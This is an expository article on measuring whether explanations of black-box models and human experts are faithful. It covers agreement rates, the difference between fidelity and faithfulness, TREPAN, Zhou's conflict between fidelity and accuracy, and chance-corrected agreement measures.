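# Agreement with a black-box expert as a test of whether an explanation is faithful

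## The expert, the explanation and the two things a test can check

A black-box expert is a decision-maker whose outputs people can observe or query but whose inner workings they do not examine. It may be a trained machine-learning model, a program that plays a game or steers a machine, or a human specialist. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, have devised many ways of explaining such an expert, and they need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. In one common test, an investigator uses the explanation to predict what the expert will do in each of a set of cases, then compares the predictions with what the expert does. The share that match is the agreement rate.

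A high agreement rate means that the explanation accurately predicts the expert's actions. People who ask for an explanation usually also want to know why the expert acts as it does, and checking whether the explanation gives the true reasons requires a separate test.

### Three experts

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that labels messages from online discussion groups "Christianity" or "Atheism" based on the set of words in each message. The classifier is right on 94% of messages outside its training set. This accuracy gives a user some reason to rely on it but doesn't show how it tells the two classes apart.

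An expert that acts, such as a game player or a robot controller, follows a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or state. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) worked with neural network policies for playing the video game Pong and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In their toy version of Pong, a state is five numbers (the ball's two coordinates, its two velocity components and the paddle's position), and the actions are left, right and stay.

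The expert can also be a person. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, gave eight hospital doctors 45 short descriptions of patients and asked for a yes or no on suspected heart failure. One described a breathless 74-year-old who could lie flat without trouble and had no ankle swelling, but had a heart rate of 120 and fluid in the lungs on a chest x-ray. The descriptions varied eight cues, and the investigators used the doctors' answers to estimate how much each cue had counted. For the three consultants, the chest x-ray had a weight of 26 out of 100 and heart rate 22; for the two junior doctors, the x-ray had a weight of 43. No description came with an agreed correct diagnosis, so these figures describe the doctors' judgements without showing whether they were correct. The doctors also rated the importance of the factors themselves,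 and those ratings are explanations that need testing like any other.

### Forms of explanation, and how each yields a prediction

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decider's behaviour that the decider itself or a separate procedure produces after the decider has been trained. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to methods that explain an already trained model. The step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer therefore counts too, because the model has already been trained. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies such reasoning alongside highlighted input text and free-text explanations. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations into fourteen formats, but four forms are enough to show how an explanation can be turned into a prediction.

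A surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that an investigator fits to the expert's outputs and offers as an explanation. The investigator collects inputs, records the expert's output for each, and trains the tree on those outputs rather than on the true answers. Each internal node of the tree tests one feature, each leaf carries an outcome, and every path from root to leaf reads as an if-then rule (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). Anyone can make a prediction by following a new case down the tree to a leaf. The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their networks have fewer than 1,000 nodes. They wanted a computer to prove properties of the trees, and trees of that size suit this purpose better than they suit a human reader.

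An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. In LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, the numbers come from a surrogate fitted around a single case. To explain the label on one message $x$, the procedure makes many copies with words deleted at random and queries the classifier on each copy $z$, which returns a probability $f(z)$ for the class. A string of zeros and ones, $z'$, records which words survive in that copy. The procedure then looks for word weights $w$ that make

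$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

small, where $\pi_x(z)$ counts copies close to the original more heavily and a cap on the number of nonzero weights keeps the result readable. The weights are the attribution. They are also a small linear formula for the classifier's behaviour near this message, so a reader can add up the weights of the words present and see whether the total favours the class. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same arithmetic for attributions generally (multiply each input by its number, then sum) and reports that explanations with few nonzero terms served best under time pressure. Many attribution methods fit no such formula. With those, treating the numbers as a linear rule is the tester's own reading of them.

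A rationale marks the part of the input that mattered, such as five words in a message. Neither a rationale nor an explanation in sentences contains numbers, and neither can be run on a new case, so a reader has to make the prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pair this with a test on counterfactual inputs, or changed versions of an input. The reader sees the original input, the expert's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for the changed version.

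The reader of an explanation can be another machine. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model whether a described patient has heart disease and why. A second model reads the answer and explanation, then predicts what the first will answer about a patient who differs in, say, age. Simulatability is how well an observer, human or machine, can predict the expert with the explanation's help. It depends on the observer as well as the explanation, because an observer who knows some cardiology may predict well without one.

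### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies, that recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background. Suppose someone tests such a classifier on 100 photographs, and two people explain it differently. One believes it answers "wolf" when the animal has a wolf's face, and the other believes it does so when there is snow.

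| Photographs | Number | Classifier's answer | Prediction from "face" | Prediction from "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 46 | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | 4 | husky | wolf | husky |
| Husky on grass | 46 | husky | husky | husky |
| Husky on snow | 4 | wolf | husky | wolf |

Task accuracy is how often a decider is right about the world. The classifier's task accuracy is 92%, which depends on the classifier and the animals, not on either explanation.

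Fidelity is how closely the predictions drawn from an explanation match the expert's outputs on a given set of inputs. Its most common measure is the agreement rate. Predictions from the face explanation match the classifier's outputs on 92 of the 100 photographs, and predictions from the snow explanation match on all 100.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the expert's decisions depend on and how the expert reaches them. The snow explanation is faithful, at least about what the answer depends on. The face explanation is unfaithful despite its 92% agreement with the classifier, because the classifier doesn't use faces.

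Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true, and the face explanation is clearly better by this measure. Its predictions are right about the animal in every photograph, so it identifies the animals more accurately than the classifier does, even though it misdescribes the classifier.

Both agreement rates hold only for this collection of photographs. The population of inputs over which an investigator averages agreement is called the test distribution. If half the animals of each species stood on snow, the face explanation would agree with the classifier on 50 photographs in 100, while the snow explanation would still agree on all of them.

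Researchers have often treated plausibility as evidence of the other properties. Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, that looking at examples is not enough, because when an explanation seems wrong, a person cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or the model is flawed. For example, LIME attributed one of the discussion-group classifier's answers to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so very probably the classifier was flawed and the explanation was correct.

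In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) worry more about the opposite error. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not establish that it is faithful either. In another imagined case, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers.

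### Two words that trade places

The literature does not consistently distinguish "fidelity" from "faithfulness". Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a model imitates the black box, and the German research centre DFKI, in its online catalogue of metrics, measures a surrogate's fidelity by comparing its outputs with the original model's. But *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as how well the explanation aligns with the model's internal workings. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats correctness, faithfulness and fidelity as the same property, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) records fidelity as a synonym of faithfulness.

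Both senses can appear in one work. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity by how well predictions match, then lists metrics for it such as "faithfulness correlation", which compares attributions with what happens when parts of the input change. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to how the model behaves near the case being explained, and their formula for unfaithfulness is the gap between two sets of outputs.

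From here on, fidelity means that the explanation's predictions match the expert's, and faithfulness means that the explanation is true about what the expert's decisions depend on and how the expert reaches them. If a paper reports "faithfulness" but compared only outputs, this report may therefore describe the result as one about fidelity.

### What someone who explains an expert may be claiming

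Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior", so explanations can make quite different kinds of claim. Suppose a person explains a Pong policy by saying "it moves left when the ball is to the left of the paddle". At the least, this is a claim about behaviour, that the policy will move left in those states. It may also be a claim about dependence, that the action depends on the two horizontal positions and would stay the same if only the ball's velocity changed. And it may be a claim about process, that the network compares the two positions and chooses the action from the result. A network that instead estimated where the ball will land, and sent the paddle there, would also move left in many of those states.

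Which claim matters depends on who is using the explanation. An engineer who only needs to predict the paddle's movements needs only the claim about behaviour. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons, a duty that Shanklin and colleagues take as their test case. The refused applicant already knows the decision and needs to know what it depended on.

Explanations of the same form can make different claims. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a rationale can mean that the decision depends on the selected features, or that those features are enough to support it. One of these claims can be true when the other is false, so someone has to specify the claim before any test can show that it is wrong.

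Some explanations of human experts also make claims about process. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, model clinicians who diagnose Alzheimer's disease. In their account, a clinician holds a belief about the patient's condition, revises it after each observation, and tends to choose the action nearest to the current belief. The belief may be biased, because it represents what the clinician thinks rather than the facts of the disease. The researchers contrast modelling this thinking with imitation learning, which only tries to reproduce actions. But their evidence consists of recorded actions and observations, the same data that imitation learning would use.

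Agreement tests the claim about behaviour directly, by comparing the action the explanation predicts with the one the expert takes. It is less clear how far a match also supports a claim about dependence or process, because two studies suggest that people can match decisions without knowing or sharing the grounds for them. Baer and colleagues had 200 people learn to predict a simulated classifier from highlighted stretches of a graph. Some predicted its decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. In the heart-failure study, the junior doctors' weighting of the cues was closer to the consultants', yet the middle-grade doctors reached the consultants' diagnoses more often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 against 0.23. Eight doctors are too few to support a general conclusion, but the pattern is the reverse of what one would expect if similar decisions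 were a reliable sign of similar grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on evaluation rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption would close the gap, but they state it so that others can debate it and do not defend it themselves.

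## Why agreement with the expert became the criterion

The case for scoring explanations by agreement needs only the claim that if an explanation predicts one action and the expert takes another, the explanation is false of the expert in that case. This claim is weaker than the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks in the 1990s based their scoring on this idea, and later work on surrogates has largely kept it. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 works that evaluate a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the black box's, the earliest from 1995.

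### What a wrong prediction proves

A single photograph of a wolf on grass can show that the wolf classifier doesn't go by the animal's face. An explanation based on the face predicts "wolf", the classifier gives a different answer, and nobody has to look inside it to see the mismatch. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) make the general point in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that anyone who describes how features drive a model's predictions implies that the description is good enough to rebuild those predictions. Other people can check whether it is.

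Selbæk and Hammer rebuild the model's outputs from an explanation with as little extra fitting as possible. One kind of explanation they test, the partial dependence plot, gives a curve for each feature. The curve's height at a given value is the model's average prediction when the investigator sets the feature to that value in every record and leaves the other features alone. To predict a new case, the researchers read each curve at the case's value, add the readings and adjust the overall level. They fit nothing else, because a flexible model trained on the curves might recover patterns that the curves don't contain. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match with the model's outputs and 0 for a predictor no better than always guessing their average. Across 13 real datasets, partial dependence curves scored 0.70. When the researchers shuffled the curves' values, the score fell to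 −0.65, so the measure is at least sensitive to deliberate damage to an explanation.

The sum of the curves scored 0.70 because it misses the model's responses to combinations of features. Each curve is still a correct average by construction, so the mismatch refutes only the claim that the curves together describe the model. LIME's explanations scored 0.54 when the researchers used the weights as given, and 0.76 when they rescaled each feature's contribution to fit the model. LIME shrinks its weights, so much of the original shortfall came from how the researchers had interpreted them.

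Agreement is therefore necessary for faithfulness, provided that the explanation fully accounts for the expert's choice in the cases it covers and that the tester correctly works out what it predicts. Many explanations are also implicitly meant to hold only most of the time, so a single miss doesn't refute them. This is one reason to count misses across many cases and report a rate.

### Why the test was attractive

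The test needs only a set of inputs and the expert's outputs on them, so it can be used on a doctor as well as on a network whose owner keeps the weights secret. For example, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used a language model to examine models that predict death or dependency in patients, some of which contained flaws planted by the researchers. The language model could query each model but not inspect it, and a typical run took 16 minutes. The surrogates it wrote differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome), compared with 0.186 for those written by the study's analyst. These differences mean the odds were off by roughly 13% and 20%.

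Agreement also makes explanations of different kinds easy to compare by putting them on one scale. Selbæk and Hammer could compare partial dependence curves with the lists of numbers produced by SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. With rescaling, SHAP still came first and LIME last, but the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.06, so the scores depend partly on the tester's choices.

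Finally, people often just want to predict what the expert will do, like the engineer who only needs to know where the Pong paddle will go. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) includes this aim in its definition of the task, which is to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour. A description with low agreement fails by that definition. But Craven also gives reasons beyond prediction for wanting such descriptions. One is validation, because people often want to know how a system arrives at its decisions before they rely on it for something like medical diagnosis.

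Agreement is worth measuring because the test is convenient and predictions are useful. A mismatch with the expert is evidence against an explanation, but a match doesn't rule out other explanations that make the same prediction.

### What would make agreement sufficient

Craven gives an example of a network small enough to check completely. It has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on total more than 9. Three rules describe it. The output is "yes" if the first three inputs are on, if the first and second are on and the fifth is off, or if the first and third are on and the fifth is off. Under the second rule, the first two inputs contribute 10, the third can only add to that, and the fourth has no effect.

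The rules match the network on all 32 possible inputs. This shows what the output depends on as well as what it is, because any change of input that alters one answer must alter the other. The fourth input, for example, doesn't appear in the rules, and changing it never changes the network's output. But the network computes its output differently, by adding up weights and comparing the total with a threshold rather than by checking three rules.

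Agreement would establish a claim about dependence if it held on every input the claim covers, including inputs that rarely or never occur in practice. A claim about process would also require ruling out other processes that give the same outputs, which comparing outputs can't do. An ordinary test set covers far too few inputs to establish even the claim about dependence. The 100 photographs of wolves and huskies, for example, are a tiny fraction of the images the classifier could receive.

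Researchers sometimes pass over this gap. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) holds that the higher a tree's fidelity, the more reliable the conclusions people draw from it. That is right for conclusions about what the network will output on similar cases, but unproven for conclusions about why. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) more carefully treats high fidelity as a sign of a "trustworthy representation of the model's local behavior", though even this can fail when fidelity is averaged over the wrong cases. In the experiments of *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the sampled points lay some distance from the case the surrogate was meant to explain, and the surrogate agreed with the model better at those points than near the case. The habit of treating a successful prediction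 as a description is older than the field. In 1960, the psychologist Paul Hoffman was already describing human judges by formulas that predicted their judgements.

### TREPAN: a tree grown to agree

Exact rules can describe Craven's small network, and early researchers tried to find exact rules for larger networks too. Many of their methods searched through possible rules and tested each against the network. In a rule about $n$ yes-or-no features, each feature can appear, appear negated or be absent, which gives $3^n$ possible rules. With 20 features, that is about 3.5 billion. Some researchers made the search easier by extracting rules for each unit inside the network and combining them. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado call these methods decompositional in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and describe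 only how its outputs relate to its inputs.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method. Its design rests on the conjecture, which Craven later spelled out, that in many domains no concise description matches a network perfectly. Anyone who accepts this has to settle for an approximation and needs a measure of how good it is.

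TREPAN builds a decision tree by treating the network as an oracle, which can be queried for its classification of any case. Like other surrogates, the tree learns from the network's classifications of the training examples, but TREPAN can also generate new cases and query the network about them. An ordinary tree-building program often chooses the lower tests from very few examples, because each test divides the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs, and in the 1995 experiments it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

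The cases TREPAN invents must fit the part of the tree it is building. If a branch covers patients over 60 with high blood pressure, every case it generates for that branch must meet both conditions. It draws the remaining values at random, according to how often each feature's values occur in the training data. Because it draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that no real patient has, and the network's answers on those still influence the tree.

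Most tree-building programs finish one branch before starting another. TREPAN instead always expands the node with the most to gain, which it finds by computing

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr).$$

Here $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at node $n$, and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the estimated share of those cases on which the tree currently agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of cases reach one node and the tree matches the network on 95% of them, while 10% reach another and the tree matches on 60%. The scores are 0.02 and 0.04, so TREPAN expands the second node first, although fewer cases arrive there. Each score is the share of all cases that reach the node and on which the tree disagrees with the network, so the scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement. Craven and Shavlik therefore use agreement with the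 network both to choose where the tree grows and to judge the result.

A node in the tree can use an m-of-n test, which lists $n$ conditions and passes a case that meets at least $m$ of them. For example, "at least two of chest pain, high cholesterol and an abnormal heart trace" is a 2-of-3 test, and a tree that tested one condition per node would need several nodes to express it. To build a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. It turns a node into a leaf when nearly all the cases that reach it probably belong to one class, and it stops when the tree reaches a size limit. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 internal nodes, the size of a complete tree with four levels of tests.

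They tried the method on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and inferring US Congress members' party from their votes. For comparison, they trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard program.

| Task | Features | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
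|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy and fidelity on test examples held back from training. Craven used these examples for fidelity because TREPAN had not used them to build the tree, which makes the estimate unbiased, and because each kind of example is as common in the test set as in the domain. The extracted trees were also small. For protein coding they averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees, although each m-of-n test takes longer to read than a single question.

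These results made a strong case for the approach. In three of the four tasks, a tree of about a dozen nodes matched its network on about 90% of cases or more. In all four, the tree was more accurate than one trained on the data. In Craven's later experiments, with six tasks and a limit of 31 internal nodes, fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. One of those tasks was diagnosing faults on telephone lines, where TREPAN imitated groups of 20 networks that were right only 65.3% of the time and matched them on 89.3% of cases.

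### The criteria of 1995, and Zhou's objection

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), published in the same year as TREPAN, proposed a classification of extraction methods that included four criteria for the quality of the rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Later researchers widely adopted these criteria, which Zhou (2004) describes in *Rule Extraction* as the field's prevailing framework. Zhou measures fidelity and accuracy as percentages of test examples. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

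A researcher who followed the framework would try to score well on all four criteria. Comprehensibility can obviously conflict with fidelity, since a short list of rules leaves out detail, but Zhou pointed to a conflict that people had overlooked, between fidelity and accuracy. It had arisen with an algorithm that Zhou and colleagues had published the year before. The algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another, and the framework gave no basis for choosing between them.

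In Zhou's notation, $h(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, $f_N(x)$ is the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ is the answer from the rules. Then

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\Pr\bigl(f_R(x)\neq f_N(x)\bigr),\qquad \text{accuracy}=1-\Pr\bigl(f_R(x)\neq h(x)\bigr).$$

The two measures conflict only on inputs the network gets wrong. There, the network's answer $f_N(x)$ differs from the true answer $h(x)$, so the rules can't match both.

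Suppose a program decides whether to admit patients with chest pain, and it is right about eight out of ten. It sends home the ninth, a 35-year-old who is having a heart attack, because it sends home everyone under 40. It admits the tenth, who has only a strained muscle, because it admits everyone over 80.

| Patients | Correct decision | Program | Rules A | Rules B | Rules C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
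| 1 to 4 | admit | admit | admit | admit | admit |
| 5 to 8 | home | home | home | home | home |
| 9 | admit | home | home | admit | home |
| 10 | home | admit | admit | home | home |
| Fidelity | | | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy | | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two scores add up to 18 for each set of rules. No set can total more, because on each case the program gets wrong, the rules can earn one point for matching the program or one for being correct, but not both. In general, if the expert errs on a share $e$ of cases, the sum of fidelity and accuracy cannot exceed $2-e$. Rules that disagreed with the program on one of the first eight patients would lose a point on both measures, so the dilemma applies only where the expert errs.

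TREPAN's published results contain the same conflict. On the promoter task, the tree and the network gave different answers on 14.3% of the test examples. The task has only two possible answers, so exactly one of them was right each time they disagreed. The network was right 3.0 percentage points more often overall, so it alone was right on about 8.7% of examples and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The network's error rate was 9.4%, so the tree was right on more than half of the examples the network got wrong. On the heart disease task, however, the same arithmetic shows that the tree repeated about nine-tenths of the network's errors.

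Whether the corrected promoter errors are desirable depends on what the tree is for, and Zhou separates two purposes. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate and comprehensible system. The rules will replace the network, so researchers should judge them by accuracy and not by fidelity. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to explain the network, so researchers should judge the rules by fidelity and not by accuracy. Zhou adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable in this second setting, because they cannot show how it works. Rules B in the example would make a better admissions policy than the program, but the hospital could not learn from them that its program sends home every patient under 40.

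An explanation with perfect fidelity cannot be more accurate than the network it explains. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that converts an entire network into a list of rules that always agrees with it. The list therefore has the same accuracy on test data as the network and makes the same mistakes.

Zhou's division is slightly too simple for the first purpose. Imitating a network can be a good way to obtain rules that will replace it, even though fidelity may be the wrong final score for those rules. TREPAN's heart-disease trees were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for C4.5 trees trained on the patients' true diagnoses. Imitation doesn't account for the whole difference, because TREPAN also used m-of-n tests, but a second program that used such tests and learned from the true diagnoses reached only 74.6%. A network that has learned a task well can label any number of invented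 cases, and those labels help even though some of them are wrong. Zhou's argument seems right for the second purpose, and it carries over to systems that act over time, where copying a mistake can also change the situations that follow.

### When a close match loses what made the expert good

One of Craven's reasons for wanting comprehensible models doesn't fit either purpose well. A network may have found relationships in the data that nobody had noticed, and scientists could learn about them from a readable description. Because the aim here is to learn about the world through the network, the description has to match the network and the network also has to be right.

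Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examines how far the first kind of match helps with the second. The study uses networks that predict a number, and the surrogate is the linear formula $g$ that comes closest to the network $f$ in mean squared error. The linearity score is the $R^2$ between the two:

$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

A score near 1 means a linear formula reproduces nearly all the variation in the network's outputs. For each dataset, Eshbaugh compares the network and its surrogate with a baseline linear model trained directly on the true outcomes.

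The first dataset is a check on the method. The outcome is $x\sin(x)$ plus a little noise, a wave that no straight line can fit. The network learned it almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The linearity score was −0.01, and both the surrogate and the baseline scored about −0.01 on the true outcome. The low fidelity correctly indicates that a line does not describe the network.

On the second dataset, which covers medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs less well than the baseline, a formula of the same kind built without the network. Against the actual costs, the surrogate scored 0.67, the baseline 0.78 and the network 0.87.

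This was partly inevitable, because the network beats the baseline by capturing something that no linear formula, including a linear surrogate, can express. The network explains 0.09 more of the variance in costs than the baseline does, and a linearity score of 0.92 leaves 0.08 of the variance in the network's outputs unmatched. A surrogate can therefore have a high average score and still miss nearly all of the network's advantage over the baseline.

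The surrogate's fall below the baseline is harder to explain. If the network returned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best line through its outputs would match the best line through the costs, and both would score 0.78. A gap must come from errors in the network or from the way the lines were fitted. If both lines were exact best fits to the data used for scoring, the gap of 0.11 would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high for medical costs. The sample or the fitting procedure probably explains some of the difference. Eshbaugh reports a single figure for each model on this dataset, with no range of error.

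The third experiment used house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested there and on the lowest and highest tenths. The linearity score, used to measure fidelity, was about 0.65 in both the middle and highest groups and 0.29 in the lowest. In the middle group, the surrogate's typical error was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. In the highest group, the surrogate did better, with an error of 0.84 against the network's 0.93. The network had not trained on incomes that high and predicted prices badly there, so the surrogate did better by departing from it. Zhou's dilemma predicts that this can happen, but the fidelity score did not reveal it.

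These results mostly count against using fidelity to learn about the world. Fidelity can still measure how well someone has described the network. The insurance surrogate was supposed to reproduce the network's outputs, and it did so closely. Its poor predictions of cost are not a defect in that description, just as the wolf classifier's mistakes are not a defect in the snow explanation. But one part of the objection does apply to explanation. A user might ask why the network does better than a simple formula. That is a question about the network, and a surrogate with a score of 0.92 may contain none of the answer, because averaging treats all variation in the outputs alike, including variation the user didn't ask about.

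Scoring an explanation against both targets helps keep the two uses apart. Selbæk and Hammer did this, measuring how well each rebuilt predictor separated the true outcomes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original models averaged 0.917, the SHAP predictor 0.895 and the LIME predictor 0.845. In these datasets, then, an explanation that matched the models well also kept most of what they had learned about the world. A linear model trained directly on the outcomes scored 0.883, so a scientist interested only in the outcomes would have done better with it than with the LIME predictor, even though LIME was explaining a more accurate model.

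## How the agreement score is computed and what to compare it with

When the expert's decisions are separate from one another, as a classifier's labels or a doctor's diagnoses are, the investigator scores an explanation by choosing a set of inputs, recording the expert's output on each, working out what the explanation predicts, applying a rule to decide whether the two match, and averaging the results. The investigator's choices in these steps can change the score a lot even if the expert and the explanation stay the same.

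### Three rules for counting a match

The simplest rule counts a match when the predicted action is the one the expert takes. If $f(x)$ is the expert's action on input $x$ and $g(x)$ is the action the explanation predicts, the agreement rate over $n$ inputs is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, score three-level decision trees with this formula. The formula discards how sure the expert was. A classifier that gives "wolf" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as answering "wolf". If the explanation implies 0.49 where the classifier has 0.51, the rule counts a complete miss, although the two are almost identical. *REVEL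 Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) raises this objection to label-based scores and averages the gaps between probabilities instead.

Many experts rank their options before choosing one. An investigator who can see the ranking may count a match whenever the predicted action is among the expert's $k$ highest-ranked actions, $T_k(x)$:

$$A_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i)\in T_k(x_i)\bigr].$$

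Top-$k$ agreement ignores the order of the expert's $k$ most probable actions and the differences between their probabilities. If an expert gives its most probable action a probability of 0.97 and its third most probable 0.001, predicting either counts as a match when $k=3$. The score never falls as $k$ grows, and every explanation reaches 100% once $k$ equals the number of available actions.

When the expert and the explanation both supply a probability for some outcome, $p_f(x)$ and $p_g(x)$, the investigator can average the squared difference:

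$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(p_g(x_i)-p_f(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is a perfect match. The score measures how closely the probabilities match, without checking whether they lead to the same decision. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have a squared difference of only 0.0004, although they lead to different answers, while 0.55 and 0.95 have a squared difference of 0.16 and lead to the same answer. Someone who wants to know what the expert will do should therefore also look at exact agreement. A doctor who only answers yes or no gives no probabilities to compare.

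### What "never brake" scores

Suppose an expert driver brakes in 10 of 100 recorded situations. The explanation "never brake" agrees with the driver 90% of the time. A second explanation, "brake when the car ahead slows", predicts braking 10 times and is right 6 times. It misses the other 4 times the driver brakes, so it agrees with the driver 92% of the time. Judged by raw agreement, it looks barely better than "never brake", which contains no information about when the driver brakes.

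Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two kept their own braking rates but braked independently of each other. For "never brake", $p_e=0\times0.1+1\times0.9=0.9$, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the second explanation, $p_e=0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$, so kappa is $(0.92-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 0.56.

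Another remedy is to compute agreement separately for each answer the expert can give. Dembinsky and colleagues report this practice for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. Averaging the separate rates gives a balanced agreement rate. The table adds a third explanation, "brake when anything is ahead", which predicts braking 30 times, including all 10 times the driver brakes.

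| Explanation | Brakings predicted | Of these, correct | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Brake when the car ahead slows | 10 | 6 | 92% | 0.56 | 78% |
| Brake when anything is ahead | 30 | 10 | 80% | 0.41 | 89% |

Each measure puts the three explanations in a different order. A passenger who wants warning of every braking should prefer "anything is ahead", even though it has the lowest agreement rate. Its kappa of 0.41 is the highest that any explanation predicting 30 brakings could reach against this driver. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa depends on how often each party gives each answer, and that it is undefined in extreme cases. For example, if the driver never braked and the explanation never predicted braking, the formula would divide by zero.

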